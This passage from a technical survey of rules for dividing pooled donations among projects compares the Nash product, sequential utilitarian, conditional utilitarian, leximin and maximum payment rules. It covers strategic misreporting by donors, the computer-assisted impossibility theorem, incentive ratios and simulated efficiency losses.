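Donor 1 gains by leaving W off her list under the Nash product rule, although the same lie hurt her under the conditional utilitarian rule. If she reports only Y, the Nash product rule spends 5/3 on W, 5/3 on Y, and 5/6 on each of X and Z. Her true utility, the total spent on W and Y, rises from 3 to 3.33. The utility of donor 5, who approves only W, drops from 3 to 1.67.

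If donor 1 hides that she likes W, she appears to depend entirely on Y, so the rule gives more weight to funding Y. Donors 2 and 5 still pay for much of W, so she continues to benefit from it. Any rule that gives extra weight to people with low utility creates this temptation, although Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove in their work on approximate strategyproofness that no lie can more than double a voter's utility under the Nash product rule.

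Barring donors from projects they claim to dislike would stop donor 1, but it would not make the rule truthful. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues show that under the Nash product rule a donor can sometimes gain by claiming to like a project she doesn't, which is never possible under leximin. Exclusion doesn't prevent this lie because it doesn't bar her from any project she likes. The paper's hand-built example has 860 voters and a computer found one with 36, so such opportunities may be rare or hard to spot.

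### When more support means less money

A project can receive less money because one more donor approves it. The smallest case that Brandt and colleagues found has four projects and nine donors. The following ballots reproduce their figures, with each donor giving 1 unit.

| Number of donors | Approved projects |
|---|---|
| 1 | a |
| 1 | a, b |
| 1 | a, c |
| 2 | b, d |
| 2 | c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d |

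The rule spends 3 units on a and 6 on d. If the donor who approved only a also approves d, spending on d falls from 6 to 5.92, spending on a falls to 1.54, and b and c get 0.77 each.

The donor now gets utility from d, so funding a for her adds less to the Nash product. But as a receives less, the donors who approve a and b, or a and c, get less utility. This makes b and c worth funding, and some of the money for them comes from d. The loss is a little over 1%, and Brandt and colleagues have found no large violation. A loss this small would hardly matter to a charity's budget, though a charity that had just campaigned for approvals might find it hard to accept.

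Oddly, merging two pools can also leave a project with a smaller share than it had in either one. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Payment Rules*, give an example with two electorates of ten and nine voters. One project gets the largest share in both, with 60% of the budget in the first and about 61% in the second, but only about 56% when the electorates merge. The merged electorate is guaranteed to choose the same division as the separate ones only if both chose exactly the same division.

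The exact amounts can also be irrational. If four donors give 1 unit each and approve {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c} and {c}, the rule spends (7 − √17)/4, or about 0.72, on each of a and b, and the remaining 2.56 on c. A computer can approximate these amounts to within a cent. Aziz and colleagues raise the more serious complaint that even experts often find it difficult to verify whether a given division is the Nash outcome. Checking is easier than this suggests, because anyone with the ballots and a spreadsheet can compute m(x) for each project. Most donors will not do that, however, and under the conditional utilitarian rule they would only need to look at a list of approval counts.

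### The sequential utilitarian rule

For approval preferences, Brandt and colleagues describe an efficient and decomposable rule that never reduces a project's funding when it gains support. They call it the sequential utilitarian rule, and Aziz and colleagues call it the fair utilitarian rule. It relies on the fact that a distribution is efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of utilities in which every donor has a positive weight. The Nash outcome maximises such a sum with weights Cᵢ/uᵢ(δ), but the sequential utilitarian rule finds its weights differently.

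Suppose all donors give 1 unit. Everyone starts with weight 1, and each project's score is the total weight of its supporters. The supporters of the highest-scoring project pay their contributions to it (or, if several tie, to the tied projects they approve), and their weights are then fixed. The rule raises the weights of the remaining donors together until another project's score matches the highest score. That project's remaining supporters then pay their contributions to it, and the process continues until everyone has paid.

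In the five-donor example, W starts with a score of 3, so donors 1, 2 and 5 pay for it. The rule then raises the weights of donors 3 and 4. Both approve X, so its score reaches 3 when their weights reach 1.5. Y and Z would reach a score of 3 only at a weight of 2, because each has one supporter whose weight is rising and another whose weight is fixed at 1. Donors 3 and 4 therefore pay for X, so W receives 3 and X receives 2, as under the Nash product rule.

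The outcome is efficient because every funded project ties for the highest score, and it is decomposable because donors pay only for projects they approve. Brandt and colleagues also prove that a project never loses funding when another donor approves it.

The two rules can divide the same donations quite differently. Suppose six donors give 1 unit each. Three of them approve a city museum and their own neighbourhood's park, with a different park for each. Each park has one other supporter, who approves nothing else. The sequential utilitarian rule spends 3 units on the museum and 1 on each park, so the museum's supporters have utility 4 and the others 1. The Nash product rule spends 1.5 on each of the four projects, which gives the museum's supporters 3 and the others 1.5. Under this rule, half of the museum supporters' money goes to the parks, even though they would prefer to pool all of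 it for the museum.

The sequential utilitarian rule produces more total utility here, 15 against 13.5, but it protects groups much less well in the worst case. Aziz and colleagues show that it can fall short of both average fair share and the core by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of voters. The Nash product rule is the only rule known to satisfy both fully.

The bigger problem for a pool of donations is that the sequential utilitarian rule is not contribution incentive-compatible. It fails even the weak form of participation, so joining can lower a donor's utility even without counting the money she gave. The smallest example known to Brandt and colleagues has five projects and 45 donors. They found none with four projects and up to 14 donors, or with five projects and up to 10 donors. A small club might never run into the problem, but a service with thousands of donors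 could not promise them that giving is worthwhile.

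## Why efficiency, truthful reporting and a share for everyone conflict

The Nash product and sequential utilitarian rules are efficient and give every donor a positive share, meaning that some money goes to a project the donor approves. But donors can sometimes gain by lying about which projects they approve. Brandt and colleagues proved in 2021 that with at least four projects and at least six donors, no rule that is efficient and gives every donor a positive share can also be strategyproof, meaning that donors never gain by lying.

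The theorem holds even for approval preferences, where Hylland's theorem does not apply and the utilitarian rule is both efficient and strategyproof. Like the utilitarian rule, every rule with those two properties must sometimes spend nothing on the projects a donor approves of. A weaker guarantee would not help, because even a single cent counts as a positive share.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

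*Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005) first showed the conflict. It proved that no symmetric rule can be efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing each of n donors that at least 1/n of the pool goes to projects they approve. A rule is symmetric if renaming the donors changes nothing and renaming the projects only moves the money along with the names. The proof requires at least five donors and 17 projects. The same conflict arises if the guarantee depends instead on the fraction of projects a donor approves, so that a donor who approves three projects out of ten is guaranteed that those three get at least three tenths of the pool.

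Aziz and colleagues recall another result from the same article: even without the fairness guarantee, no efficient rule can ensure that groups of donors never gain by lying together. Under the utilitarian rule, for example, suppose five donors give 1 unit each. Two of them approve only a, and the other three approve only b, only c and only d, respectively. The rule spends everything on a. If the last three all report {b,c,d}, each of their projects has three supporters and gets 5/3 instead of nothing.

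Bogomolnaia and colleagues conjectured that guaranteeing every donor a positive share is enough to create a conflict with efficiency and truthful reporting. They expected a proof to need many donors and projects, and they did not know whether it would also need to assume symmetry.

Ten years later, Duddy's *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* showed that the conflict arises with fewer projects if the fairness requirement is stronger. Duddy argues that a rule can guarantee 1/n to each donor and still be unfair to groups, as leximin is, and so requires the group inequality instead. A symmetric rule that satisfies this inequality can be efficient and strategyproof only if there are at most four donors or at most three projects.

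Peters proved the conjecture with Brandt and Stricker and presented the proof in his doctoral thesis, *Fair Division of the Commons* (2019). The published version followed in 2021. The proof confirmed both parts of the conjecture, that requiring a positive share is enough to cause the conflict and that symmetry is unnecessary. The three researchers were surprised by how few donors and projects the proof needed.

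| Year | Fairness requirement | Symmetry assumed? | Smallest case covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | At least 1/n of the pool for each donor | Yes | 5 donors, 17 projects |
| 2015 | Group inequality | Yes | 5 donors, 4 projects |
| 2021 | Positive share | Yes | 5 donors, 4 projects |
| 2021 | Positive share | No | 6 donors, 4 projects |

### A proof with two sets of ballots

The proof is short for symmetric rules. It uses the five-donor example, in which each donor gives 1 unit, except that donor 4 now truly approves W and X instead of X and Z. The honest ballots are then {W,Y}, {W,Z}, {X,Y}, {W,X} and {W}.

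If we swap the names of X and Y, donor 1's ballot becomes {W,X} and donor 4's becomes {W,Y}, while the other three stay the same. The result is the same collection of ballots with donors 1 and 4 swapped, so a symmetric rule must spend equal amounts on X and Y. Donor 3 approves only these two projects, so the rule must put money on both to give her a positive share. Donor 4 doesn't approve Y, so she gets less than the whole pool.

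Now suppose donor 4 reports {X,Z}. The ballots are then those of the original five-donor example. Swapping Y and Z on every ballot only swaps donor 1's ballot with donor 2's and donor 3's with donor 4's, so the rule must spend equal amounts on Y and Z. No efficient distribution funds both of them under these ballots, so both get nothing and the whole pool goes to W and X. Donor 4 truly approves W and X, so by lying she gets the whole pool spent on projects she approves.

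The same argument applies with more donors or more projects. Adding donors who approve every project doesn't affect it, because any distribution satisfies them, and neither does adding projects that nobody approves, because an efficient rule never funds them.

The argument does not show how much donor 4 gains by lying. A rule could spend one cent on each of X and Y when she is honest, and she would then gain one cent by lying. Under individual fair share, donor 3 must get at least 1 unit, so the rule must spend at least half a unit on Y. Donor 4 then gets at most 4.5 if she is honest and 5 if she lies.

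### Which requirement each rule gives up

The same two sets of ballots show how the rules differ in handling this conflict. The middle columns give donor 4's true utility, which is the total spent on W and X.

| Rule | Donor 4 reports {W,X} | Donor 4 reports {X,Z} | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5 | 5 | Positive share |
| Serial dictatorship (order 1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | Positive share |
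| Conditional utilitarian | 4.5 | 4 | Efficiency |
| Random priority | 4.25 | 3.33 | Efficiency |
| Proportional to approvals | 3.33 | 2.78 | Efficiency |
| Sequential utilitarian | 4.5 | 5 | Strategyproofness |
| Nash product | 4.35 | 5 | Strategyproofness |
| Leximin | 3.75 | 5 | Strategyproofness |

The utilitarian rule and serial dictatorship give donor 4 no reason to lie because both rules already spend the whole pool on W, but donor 3 gets nothing. Under the next three rules, donor 4 is worse off if she lies, but her lie leads them to fund both Y and Z.

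As a simple baseline, Peters includes the rule that divides the pool in proportion to the number of approvals each project receives. In the original five-donor example, it spends 3/9 of the pool on W and 2/9 on each of the others. It is strategyproof and funds every project that anyone approves, including projects whose supporters would all be just as happy with a more popular one. The conditional utilitarian rule never wastes money on such projects, so it is a much better choice if efficiency has to be given up.

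The sequential utilitarian rule gives donor 4 a gain of half a unit, the smallest that individual fair share allows in this case. Under leximin she gains 1.25 units, because that rule takes more money from W to help donor 3.

Giving up symmetry would solve the problem for these ballots. If the conditional utilitarian rule broke every tie in favour of X, both outcomes would be efficient, every donor would get something, and donor 4 would have utility 5 either way. But a tie-breaking order fixed in advance leads to inefficient outcomes under other ballots.

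The two-ballot argument can't rule out all the subtler kinds of unequal treatment an organiser could try. The general theorem rules them all out when there are six or more donors. Its proof never compares one donor with another, so it applies whatever amounts they give. This matters because an organiser has a good reason to treat donors differently when their gifts differ in size. Neither version of the theorem covers rules for exactly five donors that treat donors or projects unequally.

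### How a computer found the general proof

The proof was found with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. A rule can divide the pool in infinitely many ways, which such a program cannot handle directly, so the conditions describe only which projects receive money.

Whether a distribution satisfies positive share depends only on which projects it funds. The same is true of efficiency. Suppose a distribution is wasteful, so that some shift of money would help a donor and hurt nobody. The shift takes money only from projects that have some, so a small enough version of it is possible in any other distribution that funds the same projects. Those distributions are therefore wasteful too.

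Strategyproofness does depend on the amounts, so the authors replaced it with a weaker condition, pessimistic strategyproofness. It forbids a lie only if the lie gets the whole pool spent on projects the donor truly approves and honesty would not. In symbols, for every donor i and every false ballot A′ᵢ,

if uᵢ(f(A₁, …, A′ᵢ, …, Aₙ)) = |C|, then uᵢ(f(A₁, …, Aᵢ, …, Aₙ)) = |C|.

This condition is weak enough to allow a lie that raises a donor's utility from 1% of the pool to 99%. It is still incompatible with efficiency and a positive share, so the theorem is stronger than its usual statement.

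With four projects, there are 15 possible ballots and 15 sets of projects that a rule can fund. Six donors can therefore submit 15⁶, or about 11 million, combinations of ballots. Using one true-or-false variable for each pairing of a ballot combination with a funded set requires about 170 million variables, which is too many for the solver.

Requiring a rule to treat all donors alike and all projects alike reduces the number of combinations to check. Peters counts only 2,197 essentially different ones for six donors and 736 for five. The solver found a contradiction among them almost instantly. For five donors, the contradiction involved just two combinations, which became the basis of the short proof.

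Brandt and colleagues removed the assumption of symmetry in stages, according to seminar slides on their work. They first dropped the requirement to treat projects alike, which left about 77,000 variables, and reduced the contradiction to 81 combinations of ballots. Then they took those 81 combinations with the six donors in every possible order, which gave about 870,000 variables, and ran the solver without assuming any symmetry. It found a contradiction again, and the final proof uses 386 combinations.

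The proof, which can be checked by hand, begins with six donors who approve {a}, {b}, {a,c}, {b,c}, {a,d} and {b,d}. The first two donors approve only one project each, so the rule must fund both a and b. At least one of c and d must get nothing, because otherwise moving equal amounts from c to a and from d to b would help the first two donors and hurt nobody.

The proof first takes the case in which d gets nothing. It changes the third donor's ballot from {a,c} to {a,b,c}. If the new ballot is her true one, she could report {a,c} instead and have the whole pool spent on projects she likes. The rule must therefore spend the whole pool on projects she likes when she is honest, so d still gets nothing. Project c gets nothing either, because both its supporters also approve b, which has other supporters too. Only a and b can receive money. The proof continues this way, usually changing one ballot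 at a time, until it returns to the first combination and reaches a contradiction. This case takes 191 combinations, and the case in which d gets money takes the other 195.

### When all three requirements can be met

The conflict disappears when every division of money among undominated projects is efficient. A project is dominated if all its supporters also approve another project that has more supporters. The conditional utilitarian rule never funds dominated projects, so it meets all three requirements in these cases. Duddy's result implies that the condition always holds for pools with at most three projects or at most four donors.

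A distribution is wasteful if shifting money between projects could make someone better off and no one worse off. With three projects, any such shift either takes money from only one project or gives it to only one. If only project a loses money, each of its supporters must approve every project that gains, or she would be worse off. If only project c gains money, every supporter of a project that loses must approve c. In both cases, someone can be better off only if one of the projects losing money is dominated.

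A wasteful mix of undominated projects therefore needs at least two projects on each side of the shift. The simplest such shift takes equal amounts from Y and Z and gives them to W and X. Since W does not dominate Y, some donor approves Y but not W. To avoid a loss she must approve X, and she can't also approve Z, so her list is {X,Y}. The same reasoning for the other three pairs gives donors with the lists {W,Y}, {W,Z} and {X,Z}. These four neither gain nor lose, so a fifth donor must gain from the shift. The five-donor example has this structure, and Duddy's result also covers more complicated shifts.

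*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) turns this idea into a general test. The test is to search for two lists of undominated projects with no project in common, such as (Y, Z) and (W, X). A project may appear more than once on a list, but only up to a limit that depends on the number of donors, so the search is finite however many projects there are.

The other safe case is when the projects can be arranged in a line so that each donor approves an unbroken stretch of it. To prove this, Aziz and colleagues leave out the dominated projects, merge those with identical supporters, and number the rest along the line. Some donor approves project 1 but not project 2, and since her list has no gaps, she approves only project 1. So any change that hurts nobody must leave project 1 with at least as much money as before.

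Some donor also approves project 2 but not project 3, so her list is {2} or {1,2}. Either way, projects 1 and 2 together can't have lost money. Continuing along the line shows that, for every k, the first k projects together can't have lost money. Starting from the other end shows that the same holds for the last k. Since the size of the pool is fixed, every project must have exactly what it had before, so no improvement was possible.

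The organisers don't need to know the order or forbid ballots with gaps, because the conditional utilitarian rule doesn't use the order and gives donors no reason to lie, whatever ballots the others cast. If the donors' true lists fit on a line, honest ballots will produce an efficient outcome.

Larger pools without such a structure can also avoid a failure by chance. The theorem shows that every rule must fail for some combination of ballots, but it doesn't show how common those combinations are. Once the ballots are in, a linear program can check whether the conditional utilitarian rule's outcome is efficient.

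### Lies that only remove or only add approvals

In the short proof, donor 4 both hides W and falsely claims to like Z, so the proof does not show whether the conflict would remain if some kinds of lies were ruled out. For example, a charity platform could let donors approve only projects they have supported before. Donors could still hide projects they like, but they would find it harder to pretend to like others.

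This restriction does not help, because Peters proves that with at least five projects and five donors, every symmetric rule that is efficient and gives everyone a positive share sometimes rewards a donor for shortening her list. Suppose five donors approve {a}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,c,e} and {d,e}. Everyone who approves b or c also approves a, which has more supporters, so an efficient rule funds neither b nor c. Swapping d with e and b with c produces the same five lists in a different order, so a symmetric rule gives d and e equal amounts. Both amounts are greater than zero because the fifth donor approves only d and e and must get a positive share. The fourth donor doesn't approve d, so she gets less than the whole pool.

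If the fourth donor leaves out a and reports {c,e}, a still dominates b. Projects c and d are now interchangeable and must get equal amounts. But funding both would be wasteful, because moving c's money to a and d's money to e would help the first donor and hurt nobody. The whole pool therefore goes to a and e, both of which the fourth donor likes. Under the Nash product rule, if each donor gives 1 unit, this lie raises her utility from 4.35 to 5. Peters did not know whether the result still holds for rules that treat donors or projects unequally.

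Lies that only add approvals are easier to prevent, because leximin never rewards them and is still efficient and gives everyone a share. Leximin would suit a pool whose organisers already know what the donors like, perhaps from records of past gifts, and so can stop donors from hiding their preferences.

Leximin, however, is not decomposable. The Nash product and sequential utilitarian rules are decomposable, but under both, a donor can sometimes gain by adding false approvals. In 2023, Brandt and colleagues left open whether a rule can be efficient and decomposable without ever rewarding such lies. In 2024, Moulin asked a related question about the numbers of donors and projects for which the Nash product rule would be truthful if donors could be barred from projects they claim to dislike.

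## How large the losses and the gains from misreporting are

A rule fails strategyproofness if any donor can gain by lying, however small the gain. In the two-ballot proof, donor 4 gains 11% by lying under the sequential utilitarian rule and 33% under leximin. The impossibility theorem means that every rule must fail at something, so comparing rules requires measuring how badly each one fails.

### Three yardsticks

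The *incentive ratio* of a rule f is the largest factor by which any donor can multiply her utility by misreporting, over all possible ballots:

γ(f) = sup uᵢ(f(A₁, …, A′ᵢ, …, Aₙ)) / uᵢ(f(A₁, …, Aᵢ, …, Aₙ)).

A strategyproof rule has an incentive ratio of 1.

The measure of waste is the largest factor by which another distribution could multiply every donor's utility at once. In the example with six donors where random priority gave everyone 2.67 and the conditional utilitarian rule gave everyone 3, random priority falls short by a factor of 1.125. This measure leaves out waste that affects only some donors. In the five-donor example, the conditional utilitarian rule could have given donor 5 another half unit of utility without lowering anyone else's, but its factor is still 1. Each project has exactly one of donors 1 and 4 as a supporter, so these two donors' utilities always add up to 5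 and no distribution can raise both.

The third measure is how far a distribution falls short of average fair share. If everyone gives 1 unit, average fair share requires that any k donors who all like the same project have an average utility of at least k. In the example with the city museum and three parks, a rule could spend 2 units on each park and nothing on the museum without sending anyone's money to a project she dislikes. The museum's three supporters would then have utility 2 each, but they could have had 3 each by spending their 3 units on the museum, so this distribution falls short by a factor of 3/2.

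The table below shows worst-case results for n donors and m projects, which Aziz and colleagues collected in their 2026 paper on approximate strategyproofness. A 1 means the rule passes the test.

| Rule | Incentive ratio | Factor lost to waste | Shortfall from average fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 | grows like ∛n | grows like n |
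| Nash product | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leximin | grows like m | 1 | grows like m |
| Sequential utilitarian | grows like n | 1 | grows like n |

Leximin's ratio can't exceed m, because an equal split over all m projects would give every donor at least 1/m of the pool, and leximin gives the worst-off donor at least as much. The ratio can reach about m/2. Suppose 16 donors give 1 unit each and fill a four-by-four grid. Each row has one project, each of the first three columns has one, and the last column has three. Every donor except the one in the top left corner likes her row's project and her column's project, or two of the three column projects if she is in the last column. The donor in the top left corner likes her row's project and all six column projects.

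To give everyone a utility of t, the rule can spend t on each of the four row projects, for a total of 4t. Using the column projects instead would cost 4.5t, because the last column needs t/2 on each of its three projects. The rule therefore spends 4 units on each row project, and the corner donor has utility 4. If she reports only the first column's project, the row projects no longer satisfy her reported preferences, and serving everyone through the rows would cost 5t. The rule then switches to the column projects, all of which she likes, and her utility rises to 16.

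Under the sequential utilitarian rule, a lie can change the order in which the rule funds projects. In an example with 19 donors and four projects, a donor who likes only one project falsely claims to like another that is tied for the highest score. This breaks the tie and changes which projects are funded next, raising spending on the project she likes from 1 unit to 7.

### Why no lie more than doubles a donor's utility under the Nash product rule

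The proof for the Nash product rule rests on an inequality. Let δ be its outcome for honest ballots, with gifts of 1 unit each, and let δ′ be any other distribution. Then

Σ uⱼ(δ′)/uⱼ(δ) ≤ n, summed over the donors.

The argument that puts the Nash outcome in the core also proves this inequality.

Suppose donor i could more than double her utility with a lie that leads to δ′. Her ratio would be above 2, so the other n − 1 ratios would have to add up to less than n − 2. Aziz and colleagues show that one donor's lie can't lower their sum that far.

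If she stayed out, the rule would maximise the product of the other donors' utilities. Her taking part can lower that product, but by less than a factor of e, about 2.72, whatever she reports. By the inequality, the other donors' ratios of utility without her to utility with her add up to at most n. The product of these n − 1 ratios is therefore at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than e.

The product of the others' utilities under δ′ is therefore more than 1/e times the largest product they could have had without her, and so more than 1/e times their product under δ. The n − 1 ratios of their utilities under δ′ to their utilities under δ thus have a product of more than 1/e, so these ratios add up to more than (n − 1)·e^(−1/(n−1)), which is more than n − 2. This contradicts the assumption that she could more than double her utility.

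The proof works for any concave utilities, including linear ones, and not just for approval preferences. Concave means that additional spending never becomes more valuable as spending grows. The proof also extends to groups, so no group can more than double every member's utility by lying together. The group version covers unequal gifts too, because a gift of 5 units counts as five gifts of 1.

Even a small example comes fairly close to the limit. Six donors each give 1 unit to a pool for projects P, Q, a, b and c, and their true lists are {P,b,c}, {P,a,c}, {P,a,b}, {Q,a,b,c}, {Q} and {Q}. The Nash product rule spends 3 units on P and 3 on Q, so the fourth donor has utility 3. If she leaves Q off her list, the rule spends 2 units on Q and 1 on each of the other projects, which raises her true utility by two thirds, to 5. In larger examples of the same kind with 2ℓ donors, misreporting multiplies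 the donor's utility by 2 − 1/ℓ, which is 1.9 for 20 donors.

### Could another rule do better?

Aziz and colleagues prove that every rule that maximises a sum Σ h(uᵢ), where h is strictly increasing and strictly concave, has an incentive ratio of at least 2. The utilitarian rule has a ratio of 1, but the bound applies even to rules that are almost utilitarian and give only slight priority to the worst-off, such as maximising the sum of utilities raised to the power 0.99. It holds however slightly h curves, because on some ballots, like those in the example above, many distributions have the same total utility and the curvature alone decides between them.

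The same lower bound holds for every rule that satisfies average fair share. It also holds for every efficient rule that meets the group inequality, treats donors alike and projects alike, and keeps the same outcome when donors drop a project that received nothing. These classes cover the obvious candidates, but a rule with a weaker fairness guarantee might still be efficient and have a ratio below 2.

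Mixing the Nash outcome with an equal split over all projects lowers the ratio. With ten projects, a rule that allocates 1/11 of the pool by maximizing the Nash product and splits the rest equally has a ratio between 1.2 and 1.33. But this rule spends most of the pool regardless of the ballots.

### Lies on simulated ballots

The worst cases arise only with carefully arranged ballots, so Aziz and colleagues also tested the rules on random ones. They used ten projects and between 10 and 100 donors, and drew 1,000 sets of ballots for each number of donors in each of three models. In the first model, every donor approves each project independently with probability 0.3. In the second, donors and projects are random points in a ball of radius 1, and donors approve the projects within a distance of 0.4. In the third, each donor's ranking is a noisy copy of a common ranking, and she approves her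 favourites down to a random cutoff.

The program tried every false ballot for every donor. With 100 donors, this meant running each rule about 100,000 times per set of ballots. The table shows, for 100 donors, how often at least one donor could gain by lying and the largest factor by which any donor could gain, on average.

| Rule | Independent approvals | Points in a ball | Common ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
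| Nash product | 100%, 1.12 | 100%, 1.18 | 100%, 1.11 |
| Leximin | 97%, 1.74 | 100%, 1.74 | 99%, 1.73 |
| Sequential utilitarian | 92%, 1.17 | 75%, 1.14 | 70%, 1.10 |

Under the Nash product rule, somebody could almost always gain by lying, but never by much. The average gain was at most a factor of 1.20 for every number of donors, and the largest in any of the 30,000 sets of ballots was a factor of 1.64. Lying helps at least as often under the Nash product rule as under leximin, but the gains under leximin are several times larger. Under leximin, a donor usually gains by voting only for those of her projects that would otherwise get nothing.

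The sequential utilitarian rule does far better here than its worst case suggests. With ten donors, fewer than half of the draws had a donor who could gain by misreporting. With 100 donors, the average gain is slightly smaller than under the Nash product rule in two of the three models, but larger in the model with independent approvals. Projects in that model have similar numbers of supporters, so a single ballot can easily change the order in which they collect money. Large gains do still occur, and in one draw a donor could have multiplied her utility by 7, which is impossible under the Nash product rule.

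### How much the strategyproof rules waste

The conditional utilitarian rule and random priority leave no room for lies but can waste money. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues prove that for n ≥ 5 donors, whatever other distribution we compare it with, the conditional utilitarian rule gives at least one donor no less than the fraction

1/n + (1 − 1/∛n)·3/∛n

of what she would get there. It follows that no other distribution can multiply everyone's utility by more than 2.05 when there are 125 donors, or by more than 3.7 when there are 1,000.

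Their construction comes close to this limit. Suppose 1,000 donors give 1 unit each, and 100 of them approve a large project. Each of the other 900 approves a small project of her own and ten shared projects. Ten members of the first group also approve her own project, so it has 11 supporters, while each shared project has ten. She therefore funds her own project and has utility 1. Members of the first group have utility 190, with 100 from the large project and 90 from the 900 individual projects. Spending two thirds of the pool on the large project and the rest evenly on the shared projects would raise utility to 667 for each member of the first group and 3.7 for everyone else, at least three and a half times as much in both cases.

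Random priority can do much worse, with a worst-case loss that grows at least as fast as n/ln n. Suppose 1,000 donors form two camps of 500, each with a project that all its members like, and there is also a separate project for every set of nine donors. The first nine donors in a ranking almost always include members of both camps, so the rule picks the project that only those nine like. Each donor's average utility is about 11, although splitting the pool evenly between the two popular projects would give everyone 500. But this example requires more than two billion trillion projects.

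Aziz and colleagues also simulated random ballots, with 100 draws for each combination of 3 to 20 donors and projects. They measured total utility as a share of the highest possible total. The results for ten donors and ten projects are typical.

| Rule | Average share | Lowest share in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 96% | 86% |
| Nash product | 91% | 78% |
| Random priority | 90% | 81% |
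| Leximin | 76% | 43% |

A high share limits the waste, because multiplying everyone's utility by some factor would multiply the total by the same factor. Even in the worst of these draws, no other distribution could have raised everyone's utility more than about 16% above what the conditional utilitarian rule gave them. A low share need not mean waste. The Nash product rule and leximin waste nothing, and they fall short only because they protect donors whose projects have few supporters.

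### The price of fairness

Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) show in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* that if each of n donors is guaranteed 1/n of the pool for projects she supports, no rule for dividing the pool among m projects can always achieve more than 2/√m of the highest possible total utility.

Suppose ten donors approve only a, and another 100 donors each approve only a project of their own. If everyone gives 1 unit, each of those 100 projects must get at least 1 unit, which leaves at most 10 for a. Total utility is then at most 200, compared with 1,100 if the whole pool went to a. The rule wastes no money here, since giving more to one project means taking it from another that different donors want. Utility is 82% lower only because the rule does not spend 100 people's gifts on a project that ten others want.

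Stronger fairness guarantees barely increase this loss. With m projects, the Nash product rule always achieves at least 2/√m − 2/m of the highest possible total utility, which is 43% for ten projects and 18% for 100. The proof uses average fair share. If a₁ donors support the most popular project, their utilities add up to at least a₁². If a₂ is the largest number of remaining donors who support the same project, their utilities add up to at least a₂², and so on. The total is therefore at least a₁² + a₂² + …, while the highest possible total is a₁·n. The least favourable group sizes give the bound.

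The conditional utilitarian rule has the same guarantee, because the Nash outcome is decomposable and no decomposable distribution has a higher total than the conditional rule's. This also limits the rule's waste. With ten projects, no other distribution can multiply everyone's utility by more than 2.3, however many people contribute. The bad example with 1,000 donors has 1,801 projects. Leximin guarantees only 1/m of the highest total with m projects, or 10% with ten.

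A rule can guarantee a higher total utility if it protects groups of donors less. The rule that maximises the sum of the square roots of utilities guarantees a share of the highest possible total that shrinks only like 1/∛m. But if a tenth of the donors agree on a project, they are guaranteed an average of only 1% of the pool for projects they like, instead of 10%.

In simulations with 1,000 donors and 10 or 50 projects, Michorzewski and colleagues found that the conditional utilitarian rule reached between 92% and 99% of the highest total on average, depending on the model. The Nash product rule reached 85% to 97% and leximin 72% to 97%. The lowest shares in any single draw were 70%, 66% and 49%, respectively.

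### A simpler rule that nearly achieves average fair share

Counting only the donors who have not yet paid also works as a rule by itself. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) call it the maximum payment rule in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*. The supporters of the most popular project give it their whole contributions. The project with the most supporters among the remaining donors then receives those supporters' contributions, and this repeats until everyone has paid. In the five-donor example, donors 1, 2 and 5 pay for W and donors 3 and 4 pay for X, which is also the Nash outcome.

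Recounting matters most for donors whose shared project is slightly less popular than their other projects. Suppose 20 donors give 1 unit each. Nine of them each approve the same theatre and a different club. Another nine approve a hospital and all nine clubs, and the last two approve only the hospital. Each club has ten supporters and the theatre has nine, so under the conditional utilitarian rule the theatre's supporters each pay for their own club and have utility 1. Average fair share requires that they get 9. Under the maximum payment rule, the hospital's 11 supporters pay first. Each club then has only one supporter who hasn't paid, while the theatre still has nine, so the theatre gets 9 units.

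The maximum payment rule never falls short of average fair share by more than a factor of 2, but for the conditional utilitarian rule the factor can reach n/2 − 1, as it does here. Under the maximum payment rule, a project also never loses money by gaining a supporter. Aziz and colleagues studied a wider family of rules, in which donors may pay in instalments, and found that none can guarantee a factor below 3/2. One rule achieves 3/2 by cutting a donor's willingness to pay to a third of its previous level each time she pays for a project, but under that rule gaining a supporter can reduce a project's funding.

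The maximum payment rule is inefficient, and donors can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, another distribution could multiply everyone's utility by a factor that grows like log n. To see how a donor can gain by misreporting, suppose 24 donors give 1 unit each, of whom nine approve {a}, three {a,b}, ten {b,c} and two {c}. The rule spends 13 units on b, 9 on a and 2 on c. If one of the donors who like only c adds a to her list, a ties with b. If the tie-break favours a, it collects 13 units, the ten donors who like b and c then pay for c, and her utility rises from 2 to 11.

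Donors could also gain by misreporting on random ballots. With independent approvals and 100 donors, the best lie multiplied a donor's utility by 2.52 on average, and by 37 in one draw with 90 donors. The average was only 1.29 when donors' rankings resembled a common ranking, because the most popular projects had clear leads.

### What a real donor could gain

The incentive ratio assumes a donor who knows everyone else's ballot and finds the best possible lie. The simulation averages describe the donor with the most to gain in each draw, and most donors would gain less. A donor who doesn't know the other ballots risks losing by lying. In the five-donor example, donor 1 gains 11% under the Nash product rule by hiding W. If donor 3 tries the same thing by hiding X, the rule spends about 2.24 on W and 1.38 on each of Y and Z. Donor 4's money, which had helped to pay for X, now goes to Z, and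 donor 3's utility drops from 2 to 1.38.

A lie that helps the liar only a little can also greatly harm someone else, as donor 1's lie harms donor 5. Incentive ratios don't measure this harm, and a platform concerned with fairness might care more about donor 5's loss than about donor 1's gain.

In a pool of thousands of donors, one ballot usually changes little, and Aziz and colleagues suggest that groups that misreport together are a more plausible threat. For example, a charity could ask its supporters to leave a popular hospital off their lists. The limit of 2 under the Nash product rule still applies to such a campaign, but the simulations tested only lies by individual donors, in pools of at most 100 donors with equal influence.

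Real ballots may also differ from all of these models. Donors to the same charities tend to have similar interests, and a few projects are usually far better known than the rest. The little evidence from real votes concerns how much total utility is lost by requiring fairness. Aziz and colleagues report that Fain, Goel and Munagala found that, in some participatory budgeting data, outcomes in the core often coincided with those that maximised total utility.

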